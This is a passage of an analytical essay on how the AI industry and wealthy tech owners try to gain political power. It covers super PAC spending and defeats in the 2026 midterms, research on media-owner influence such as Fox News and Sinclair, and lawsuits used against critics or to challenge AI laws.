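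Fairshake also advertises its winning record, saying it backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

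A very high win rate is no evidence that a group can decide elections, because the group can get one by giving small sums to candidates who are already certain to win. Those gifts may still bring access, since Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that known donors get to see more senior people. But Fairshake's power over legislators depended on their belief that it could decide elections, and White argues that Brown's return has weakened that belief. The crypto industry's next priority, a broader bill called the Clarity Act, had already run into trouble in the Senate over ethics rules for the president's own crypto dealings, and Fairshake's money did not resolve that dispute.

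### November 2026

After the Bores race, the AI networks grew cautious. By late October they had spent about $8.5 million on general-election campaigns, and only 5% of their direct spending over the whole cycle had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge calculated. Most of the other general-election money went to safe seats. In all, AI super PACs, including smaller groups, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by the end of the cycle. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

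The industry spent more on the race in South Carolina, which usually elects Republicans easily, than on any other close general-election race. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, made this support her main line of attack. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline", set up a website under that name, and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

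Money from the other network, Public First, did no better. Its Republican arm spent about $857,000 on a challenger in a Florida House race who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed with less than a third as much. Most Republicans in close races whom either network supported lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress and many of these Republicans would have lost with or without it.

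The $79 million also leaves out the largest donor, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Musk gave more than $400 million in the midterms, over five times the total for the AI super PACs (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Analysts don't count this as AI money because he also has interests in rockets, cars and much else, but it should count for anyone worried about the owners of frontier AI companies. His spending didn't bring good results either. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) lists his candidate in Texas among the losers, along with two billionaires who ran for office themselves. The rich did better in California, where a proposed wealth tax was trailing in the count.

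Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If political spending were earning the return that makes Zingales's circle grow, the donors should have been spending more by then. Instead they were holding back $20 million, which suggests that they agreed with Altman or expected the money to be more useful as a threat in the next cycle.

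### Public hostility as a counterweight

The AI industry is unpopular, and its opponents can use that without spending money. In March 2026, 57% of voters in an NBC News poll thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Over three-quarters of Americans told CNN in September that they had fears or concerns about AI's growth. Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building data centres in their area. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

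Public dislike of AI has not made it a top issue, however. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI had risen in importance faster than any other but ranked only 29th. A legislator can usually side with the industry on an issue the public ranks that low and still be re-elected.

Data centres are the exception, and Olson's theory helps to explain why. The burden of a data centre falls on particular people, who may face higher electricity bills, noise and a building site next door. They know they are affected, live near one another, and can vote on that single question in a local ballot measure. A rule on who is liable when an AI model causes harm, or on whether Congress may override a state's safety law, spreads its burden over the whole country. Few voters rejected Graham over federal preemption. The backlash of 2026 therefore seems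 to have given the public a strong check on where AI companies can build data centres, but a much weaker one on the rules for their AI models.

Critics of the industry are trying to bring public anger over AI into election campaigns. Guardrails Alliance, a group that favours regulation, ran ads attacking candidates from both parties over their positions on AI, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran similar ads against Republicans in four states. Curi contrasts them with Leading the Future and Public First, whose ads largely avoided the subject. If AI keeps becoming a more important issue to voters, the industry will find it more expensive to oppose the public quietly. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that some candidates were already competing to appear more supportive of AI safety.

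### Influence between elections

Most of an industry's contact with government happens outside campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to their disclosures. OpenAI had spent $260,000 in 2023. Meta, which also lobbies on social media and other issues, spent about $26 million in 2025. These sums are small compared with super PAC money. The Brockmans' donation to Leading the Future alone was about eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying that year.

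Lobbying budgets, however, leave out much of the industry's influence. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers think the problem is. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten described academic capture, where researchers depend on company money or computing power, and nine pointed to companies' control over information about their own systems. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious firms, and seven mentioned the industry's influence on the media. The experts worried most about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that stress some goals at the expense of others.

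Seventeen interviews can't establish how much any of this changes policy. The experts reported their beliefs, and people who study regulatory capture may be inclined to see it. But their answers fit the experimental evidence on access quite well. Legislators have to rely on someone to explain what a frontier model can do. The companies know more about that than anyone else, and losing a Senate race in South Carolina doesn't reduce their advantage. Outsiders who doubt the companies' explanation often can't check it.

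### The fight over state laws

The clearest test of how much the industry has gained is its campaign for a federal law that would override state rules on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as part of a large budget bill. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Leading the Future launched a few weeks later and set out to elect a Congress that would pass an override. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to get one through with the annual defence bill. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed an override, and the main new bills to regulate frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place.

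The industry did better with the president. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. The White House has also pressured a Utah state legislator over an AI bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Campaign Legal Center describes policies like these as a return on the millions of dollars that AI companies and executives gave to Trump's inauguration. The timing is consistent with that, but the Trump administration had built much of its economic programme around AI and had its own reasons to want state rules removed. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry's intent is clear and the policy moved towards what it wanted, but it's much harder to show that the donations caused the change.

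In the states, companies have more often weakened or delayed laws than stopped them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for advanced AI in 2024, citing its effect on innovation, and signed a narrower one a year later. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against both bills. It is debatable whether the changes served the public, since a lighter law may also be more workable. If this is capture at all, it looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture than like companies writing the rules.

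A few allies in Congress can be enough to block a law. The Intercept's Matt Sledge suggests this is why donors fund candidates in safe seats, who may sit on a relevant committee for decades. Blocking laws would prevent strict federal rules, which is a large part of what the industry wants, but it wouldn't remove any state laws. Leading the Future needs Congress to act for that. A president can do part of this without Congress, as the 2025 order showed, so an AI company may gain more from one friendly administration than from dozens of House races. But the next president can revoke an executive order immediately.

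## How much can a media owner change politics?

Owning media could be a less visible route to political influence than the donations that did so little for the AI industry in 2026. A super PAC pays to reach voters for a few weeks before an election and has to report what it spends, while the owner of a television network has an audience all year and US campaign-finance law exempts news coverage and commentary. There is good evidence that slanted television has shifted votes, mostly by less than a percentage point. It is harder to show that the owner was responsible, since a different owner might have given the same viewers the same programmes.

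### Fox News

Comparing people who watch Fox News with people who don't reveals little about the channel's influence, because conservatives choose to watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, avoided this problem by using the channel's haphazard spread across towns. When Rupert Murdoch launched it in October 1996, cable systems had little room for new channels, and each cable company negotiated its own deal. Whether a town had Fox therefore depended heavily on which company served it. By November 2000, AT&T's cable affiliates carried Fox in 32.5% of the sampled towns they served, while Adelphia, which reached an agreement later, carried it in 7.5%.

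DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox News than in similar towns that hadn't. The towns that gained it had not been drifting towards the Republicans before the channel existed. Since only about 35% of American households could get Fox News, the national effect was about 200,000 votes. That is too few to matter in most presidential elections, but George W. Bush won the 2000 election by 537 votes in Florida.

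The effect on each viewer is much less certain. If Fox's viewers are defined as everyone who remembered watching it in the past week, Fox persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If they are defined as only people who recorded at least half an hour in a diary, the figure is 11% to 28%, because the same number of votes is divided among fewer viewers. The study's data were also unreliable. An earlier draft found no effect, and Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places counted as having no Fox in 2000 did have it. With better data, they still found an effect of roughly the same size.

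Martin and Yurukoglu's own method relies on channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65, and Fox's number in a given town depended largely on which slots were free when it arrived. A typical difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people who watched more because of it. Satellite customers saw the same national line-up everywhere, and they didn't watch more Fox in places where cable gave it a low number. This suggests that cable companies weren't giving Fox low numbers in places that already liked it.

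From these results Martin and Yurukoglu built a model of how viewers choose channels and how the channels change them. They estimated that removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. If the last figure is right, John McCain could have lost to Barack Obama by about 20 points without Fox, instead of seven. These estimates deserve much less confidence than the measurement they are based on, because they extrapolate from the effect of watching a few extra minutes a week to the effect of removing an entire channel.

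Neither study has direct evidence of what Murdoch did. The closest evidence is Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate that Fox was well to the right of the position that would have drawn the most viewers. If that is correct, demand alone doesn't explain the slant, and somebody accepted a smaller audience for the sake of conviction or influence. But they also cite earlier research finding that owners' politics were not an important cause of slant in American newspapers, and their estimate of the effect of watching more MSNBC, Fox's liberal rival, was close to zero and imprecise.

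### When the owner changes

A sale gives better evidence about owners, because the outlet and its audience stay the same. In September 2017, Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative-leaning company with nearly 200 American television stations, bought another 14, ten of which produced their own local news. Researchers compared transcripts from those ten and from rival stations in the same markets, before and after the sale. Sinclair's new stations increased the share of airtime they gave to national politics by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of the usual level, mostly by cutting coverage of local politics. Their language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, enough to take a station from the middle of the national range to the right of about five in six others.

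Saving money explains part of this, since a company can make a national segment once and show it in dozens of cities. An owner with no political views would have the same reason to use national segments, but no reason to move coverage to the right. The transcripts ended in December 2017, so they cover only the first four months, and they don't measure any effect on votes. Later work on more than 600 stations found that Sinclair cut local coverage by about a tenth after a purchase, while other chains changed it in different directions.

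Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, used changes of media ownership in Hungary to study favours between owners and the government. They found that the government gave large advertising favours to outlets with connected owners, and that those outlets returned large favours in how they covered corruption. Both shifted sharply around ownership changes, whereas an outlet's readership, the usual commercial reason to advertise in it, doesn't change overnight.

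Szeidl and Szucs also reported in a 2017 draft that the advertising and the helpful coverage both stopped when the government broke with the investor who controlled most of the favoured media. This looks more like a bargain than shared beliefs, although the investor may also have come to think worse of the government after they fell out. We can't tell from this design how far the coverage affected Hungarian elections.

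Silvio Berlusconi's television network may have helped him win votes without covering politics. Mediaset reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s, when it broadcast only entertainment. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, when he first ran, and that the difference lasted for five elections. The effect came from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children were less civic-minded as adults and scored lower on measures of cognitive skill, which Durante and his co-authors think made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. The study is strong evidence that television can have lasting political effects. It is weak evidence that an owner can produce them deliberately, because Berlusconi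 can hardly have planned them a decade before he entered politics.

### Who owns what at the end of 2026

Several of the people who now control large American media outlets also have a lot at stake in AI or in the government's goodwill, and the Ellison family has a stake in both. On October 6, 2026, Paramount completed its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, now named Skydance (CBS News, *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance*). David Ellison runs the company. His father, Larry, is an ally of President Trump and co-founded Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies. *Paramount Strikes Deal With State AGs* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company's leaders held a dinner in April "honoring the Trump White House", and that twelve states settled an antitrust suit against the merger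 in September. California's attorney general said the settlement protected competition, consumers and workers, but it did not address whether one family should control two national newsrooms.

The best-documented intervention at CBS came from Bari Weiss, an opinion journalist whom Ellison made editor-in-chief of CBS News in October 2025. That December, she pulled a *60 Minutes* report about Venezuelans whom the US had deported to a prison in El Salvador, shortly before it was due to air. Weiss said it needed more reporting, while the correspondent called the decision political. CBS broadcast the report in January. No public evidence shows that Ellison ordered the delay, but owners who choose the editors seldom need to give such orders.

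At CNN there is only suspicion so far. *Paramount Skydance closes $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery takeover* (2026) reports that Ellison has kept Mark Thompson in charge, separately from Weiss, and that he said "Correct" when the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper asked if he was pledging not to interfere in its coverage. He also backed CNN in its fight against a White House ban on its reporters and promised an independent board to protect it from political interference. Klawans (2026), in *What is the future of CNN under Skydance?*, contrasts these pledges with Ellison's closeness to Trump. Thompson and Weiss both report to Ellison, though, and Skydance has promised $6 billion in savings over three years. Combining the two newsrooms would be an obvious way to save money, and people were still speculating in late November that it will happen, judging by Swann (2026), in *I've Wondered If Bari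 Weiss' CBS News Will Merge With CNN*.

Oracle also has a share of TikTok. In January 2026, TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, handed responsibility for American users' data, the recommendation algorithm and content moderation to a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, took 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. A 2024 law had required a sale or a ban, and Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while his administration helped to arrange the deal. Within days of the handover, users complained that they couldn't post videos critical of the government. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. The complaints prove little by themselves, since a technical fault and deliberate suppression would look much the same to users.

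Jeff Bezos has openly intervened at the *Washington Post*. He is the largest individual shareholder in Amazon, which rents computing power to AI companies and has invested billions in Anthropic. In October 2024 the *Post* dropped a planned endorsement of Kamala Harris, and Bezos defended the decision in the paper. Common Dreams' *WaPo Opinion Editor Resigns After Bezos Orders Focus on Defending 'Free Markets'* (2025) reported that in February 2025 he told the opinion section to promote personal liberties and free markets, and that its editor resigned. The editor who took over to carry out the change left in the summer of 2026, according to Raw Story's *Washington Post rocked as opinions editor abruptly hits the exits* (2026).

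Other charges against Bezos are weaker. Noah's *Jeff Bezos's Washington Post Is Obsessed With Union-Bashing* (2026) argues that the paper's editorials on labour always favour its owner's financial interests. That may be so, but someone who sincerely believed in free markets would probably publish much the same editorials. In February 2026 the *Post* closed its sports desk and cut its international and local reporting. Techdirt's *Jeff Bezos Is Destroying What's Left Of The Washington Post* (2026) presents this as an attempt to please those in power, but a newspaper that is losing money also has ordinary reasons to cut staff. None of this shows that Bezos directs the paper's news reporting, as distinct from its opinion pages.

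Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and renamed it X. xAI acquired it in 2025, so a frontier AI developer and a major channel for political news now belong to the same company. In December 2022 X suspended several journalists who had covered an account that tracked Musk's private jet. Two months later the technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that engineers had altered the feed to promote his posts after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Outsiders can less easily establish whether X also favours Musk's political allies, because they don't know what the feed would have shown under another owner.

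### Money from AI companies

News organisations that AI companies don't own may still come to depend on them. In May 2024 News Corp, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, licensed its articles to OpenAI in a deal that the *Journal* said could be worth $250 million or more over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Each deal's yearly payments come to less than 1% of the publisher's annual revenue, but they matter more to profits, since licensing existing articles costs very little. Smaller publishers, which have fewer resources, may be easier to influence, but most keep their terms secret.

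Publishers depend more on technology companies for readers than for licence fees. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Part of that gap is probably due to the kinds of question that bring up a summary. A platform can also cut publishers off. In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay for it under a new law.

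No study comparable to the one on Hungarian advertising has examined AI licensing, so its effect on coverage is unknown. In Besley and Prat's model of bought silence, a licence would lower the cost of buying an outlet's silence, because it is a lawful way to pay the outlet. But large publishers have not acted as if they were afraid of offending AI companies. The *Times* took Amazon's money while suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and News Corp sued the AI search company Perplexity a few months after signing with OpenAI. With several AI companies bidding for articles, a publisher that offends one can sell to another. It would have less freedom to do so if one or two companies dominated the market.

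### Can audiences leave?

People who doubt that owners have much power point out that audiences can switch to other outlets, that there are more of them than ever, and that owners disagree with one another.

Audiences do leave when they notice an owner interfering. More than 250,000 people, about a tenth of all subscribers, cancelled after the *Post* dropped its endorsement of Harris. But the lost revenue was trivial next to Bezos's fortune, and he went further four months later. Losing readers restrains an owner who wants the paper to make money much more than one who wants something else from it. The readers who stay are also those who object less to the interference.

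The change in audience at Sinclair's newly acquired stations was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the stations it had owned for longer drew only about one percentage point fewer viewers than their local rivals. People also watch local news for the weather, crime and sport, and few will give those up to avoid a few minutes of national politics.

The number of outlets matters more than any one owner's politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the cable news channels could influence elections far more if one owner controlled them all. Both results suggest that the merger of CBS and CNN is the greater concern, though they still compete with Fox, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and many online sources. The midterms also showed a limit to these owners' influence. Trump's party lost Congress a month after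 Skydance took over CNN, even though X and the *Post* were also owned by men who had courted him.

Media owners disagree, even about AI. Musk supported the 2024 California safety bill that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed. But their coverage could still soften in the same direction, without any of them consulting the others, because each has a separate reason to avoid offending the president. Skydance needed federal approval for its mergers, and Musk's and Bezos's rocket companies compete for federal contracts.

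## How do lawsuits entrench power, and when do they check it?

Media owners who need a favour from the government may give in to a lawsuit they could have won. In July 2025 Paramount, which was waiting for federal approval of its merger with Skydance, paid $16 million to settle a suit by President Trump over how *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris. Many media lawyers thought the suit was weak. Regulators approved the merger about three weeks later. Companies and their owners also sue critics and rivals and challenge laws they dislike, but the courts sometimes rule against them.

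### Why frequent litigants do better

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter published "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead". In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call it perhaps the most influential article ever written on law and society. Galanter divided litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", such as insurers and large companies, who go often. Repeat players know the procedures, keep specialist lawyers, and can accept losing one case because they have hundreds of others.

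Companies can also litigate to shape the law. Suppose a company faces 1,000 similar claims of $100,000 each, and an unusually strong one is due for trial first. Losing could set a precedent that costs the company $100 million, so it offers that plaintiff $500,000 to settle. The plaintiff will never sue again, so they have little reason to refuse five times the value of their claim to help the other claimants. The company then waits for a weak claim, fights it through the appeals courts, and uses the ruling against the remaining claimants. If it does this repeatedly, the precedents will come mostly from cases it chose to fight.

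Anthropic's dispute with book authors partly followed this pattern. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, but that the company must stand trial for building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. Because of the settlement, no appeals court would review the favourable ruling on training in that case. But the authors, though one-shotters, won a large sum because a class action let them sue as a group.

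In US federal appeals between 1925 and 1988, well-resourced repeat players won much more often than individuals. Settling weak cases raises a party's win rate in the rest, so this doesn't prove that judges favoured them. *A Classic at 25*, a later reflection on Galanter's essay, argues that success in court explains relatively little of the power of the "haves". Success in court may explain even less when a company sues a critic, since the company can get what it wants without winning.

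### Exhausting a critic

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) can deter critics even if it fails, because in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. If a company with $10 billion in revenue sues a nonprofit with a $10 million budget over a critical report, and each spends $3 million before the company loses, the company has spent 0.03% of its revenue and the nonprofit 30% of its budget. Other critics of the company will notice that the nonprofit could have avoided this expense by withdrawing its report at the start.

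Musk's company X sued two of its critics in 2023, with very different results. In July it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X said the group had broken its terms of service by "scraping", or automatically collecting, public posts, and that the reports had driven advertisers away. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show the reports were false. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that X had sued "in order to punish CCDH for CCDH publications that criticized X Corp.", as quoted by YubaNet. X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned data security rather than speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*.

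X filed the other suit in November 2023 against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had published screenshots of big companies' ads beside neo-Nazi posts. X did not deny that the ads had appeared there. It argued, CNN reported, that the group's testing did not represent what real users see. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, called the suit a classic SLAPP. X sued in Fort Worth, Texas, although at the time it was based in San Francisco and Media Matters in Washington. In August 2024 a judge who had owned shares in Musk's car company, Tesla, let the case go ahead (Hetzner, 2024).

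Nearly two years later the parties were still arguing over documents. *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the court told Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process. In July the court ordered X to produce public posts that the company had deleted. X had meanwhile sued in Ireland and Singapore. An American court blocked those suits for a time, but Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court lifted the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. By July 2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees and had considered closing, according to the *New York Times*.

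X may still have a valid complaint. A test designed to produce an alarming screenshot can mislead advertisers, and no jury has decided whether this one did. But even if Media Matters wins, the case will have taken years of work and money that it could have spent on other reporting.

A third target, the World Federation of Advertisers, gave in within days of being sued. X filed the suit in August 2024, accusing the federation of organising a boycott. The complaint centred on a small programme that helped advertisers avoid harmful content. The federation closed the programme and said that the suit had drained its resources. X dropped its claims against the federation in July 2026, as Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme* reported, almost two years after the programme closed.

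### Anti-SLAPP laws

CCDH won quickly partly because of California's anti-SLAPP law. Someone sued over speech on a public issue can ask the judge to strike the claim early, and the plaintiff must then show a reasonable chance of winning. The law usually pauses demands for documents in the meantime, and a defendant who succeeds can recover legal fees. In the example above, the nonprofit might spend $200,000 instead of $3 million and get most of the $200,000 back.

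More than 30 US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but plaintiffs can often avoid them by choosing a different court. Texas has one, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled in 2019 that the law doesn't apply in federal cases, so Media Matters couldn't use it in its Fort Worth case.

Federal courts in California still apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, but in October 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states weakened it. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman et al., 2025) explains that a defendant whose anti-SLAPP motion fails in those courts can no longer appeal immediately. The defendant may have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court reviews the motion. The change also has a reasonable purpose, because those appeals could delay plaintiffs with good claims.

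Even a defendant who wins may not recover their legal fees. MediaLawLetter (2026) reports that a court dismissed a defamation claim by Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, but refused to award the defendant legal fees under New York's law.

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024. Its supporters call it "Daphne's law" after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. The directive lets judges dismiss clearly unfounded claims early, make the plaintiff put up money for the defendant's costs, and penalise abusive suits. It covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it usually doesn't apply when a tycoon sues a newspaper in their own country. Governments had until May 2026 to put it into national law, so there is not yet good evidence on whether it works.

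There is little data anywhere on how often such suits silence critics. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe counted more than 1,000 cases between 2010 and 2023, but its count depends on targets coming forward and on its own judgement about which suits are abusive. Court records don't include articles that editors dropped after receiving a lawyer's letter. There is also no good estimate of how many more critics speak up where an anti-SLAPP law protects them. The case for these laws rests on calculations of legal costs and on examples like CCDH, which are persuasive but can't show how large the problem is.

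### Paying for someone else's suit

Rich people can fund other people's lawsuits instead of suing in their own names. In 2007 the gossip publisher Gawker revealed that Peter Thiel, a billionaire technology investor, was gay. Five years later it published part of a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on lawsuits against the company, including Hogan's. In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and the public learned of Thiel's role two months later.

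Gawker could have appealed, but it might have had to post a $50 million bond to stop Hogan from collecting in the meantime. It filed for bankruptcy in June, and its main site closed in August. In November it settled with Hogan for $31 million, so no appeals court reviewed the verdict. Gawker had some reason to expect a better result on appeal, because in 2014 a Florida appeals court had overturned an order to take the material down.

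A funder's aims can change how lawyers fight a case. Hogan's lawyers dropped a claim that Gawker's insurer might have covered, which made more sense for a funder who wanted to hurt Gawker than for a plaintiff who mainly wanted to be paid. Thiel told the *New York Times* that his aim was deterrence more than revenge.

Hogan's suit against Gawker wasn't a SLAPP in the usual sense, because it succeeded and many people who disliked Thiel's role thought it should have. Outside funding also lets people with little money sue the powerful, and American civil rights groups have relied on it for decades. Critics of the Gawker case worry that one rich person with a grudge decided whether a publisher survived, while the jury and the public knew nothing about his involvement.

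### Subpoenas

In an American civil case, either side can demand documents from people who aren't parties to it. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a suit by Musk, who accused it of abandoning its founding mission as a nonprofit. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News.

One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI safety. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home at dinner time, and that OpenAI wanted his private communications about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk.

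That explanation is plausible for the questions about funding. Musk was suing OpenAI while building a competitor, and he had given $10 million to another of the seven, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. It explains less well why OpenAI asked about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog that also received a subpoena, said that insurers refused to cover the group afterward. If so, the subpoena hurt the group whatever OpenAI intended.

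It didn't silence all seven. Encode refused to hand over its documents and kept campaigning, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is now among the lawyers suing OpenAI and four other AI developers.

Government agencies can make similar demands without filing a suit. After Musk's dispute with Media Matters began, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the group. A judge halted the investigation in August 2025, finding that it was motivated by "retaliatory animus", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The litigation continued into 2026. Media Matters had to pay to defend itself against both a company and a federal agency, although no public evidence shows that Musk asked for the investigation.

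### Asking courts to strike down laws

A company that loses in a legislature can try again in court, and a victory there may last longer. Legislators can rewrite a statute every year, but they can't simply pass it again after a judge rules it unconstitutional. Galanter's point about shaping the law therefore applies to regulation.

X and its sister company xAI have brought several such challenges. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies tell the state how they moderated hate speech and disinformation. The court accepted that the state had a reasonable interest in transparency but found that the Constitution took precedence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which quotes the opinion. In August 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked a California law on election deepfakes, and the state appealed. According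 to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represented the platform, the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

Courts have also ruled against X and xAI. In August 2026 a judge dismissed X's suit against a New York law that requires large platforms to disclose how they deal with hate speech (The Jerusalem Post, *Judge rejects Musk's X lawsuit over New York hate speech law*). xAI failed to get an injunction against a California law that requires AI developers to disclose what is in their training data. It appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California was defending the ruling in July 2026 (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

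xAI had federal help in Minnesota, where it is challenging a ban on "nudify" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company while the judge considered whether to block the law, Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had already told the department to set up a task force to challenge them. With that help, a company gains the most experienced litigant in the country as an ally, and the state has to answer both. The department might have taken xAI's side whoever owned it, but Musk was also the largest donor in that year's midterms.

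States sometimes repeal laws before a court rules on them. Colorado had already repealed its algorithmic discrimination law by July 2026, when the Trump administration was still citing it as an example of what it opposed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Some of these challenges deserve to succeed. California's deepfake law would have let the state decide which election posts were deceptive, and a captured government could use that power against its critics. X used the First Amendment to challenge California's disclosure law, but the same amendment protected CCDH when X sued it. A rule that made it much harder for companies to bring free-speech claims would probably also weaken the protection their critics rely on.

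### Courts against the powerful

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far a court may go to protect a company from the government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the dispute began when it refused to relax its limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each label in a different court. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the labels to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

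A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter its models to prevent some military uses. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude, Anthropic's model, from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

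The dispute matters for capture because a government that can punish any AI company for refusing a request can use all of them for its own ends. The San Francisco ruling makes that harder. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, where control of advanced AI would probably matter most.

Musk's suit against OpenAI is a less reliable kind of check. Whether OpenAI had kept its promises to the public was a serious question, but the person with the money to take it to trial was a competitor who would have gained from winning. Musk asked for $150 billion, and a jury rejected the claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

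State attorneys general are better placed to represent the public because they are repeat players themselves, have public money, and in most states must answer to voters. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Galanter asked whether people with few resources could get more from the law by acting together, and coordinated suits by public officials are one way to do that.

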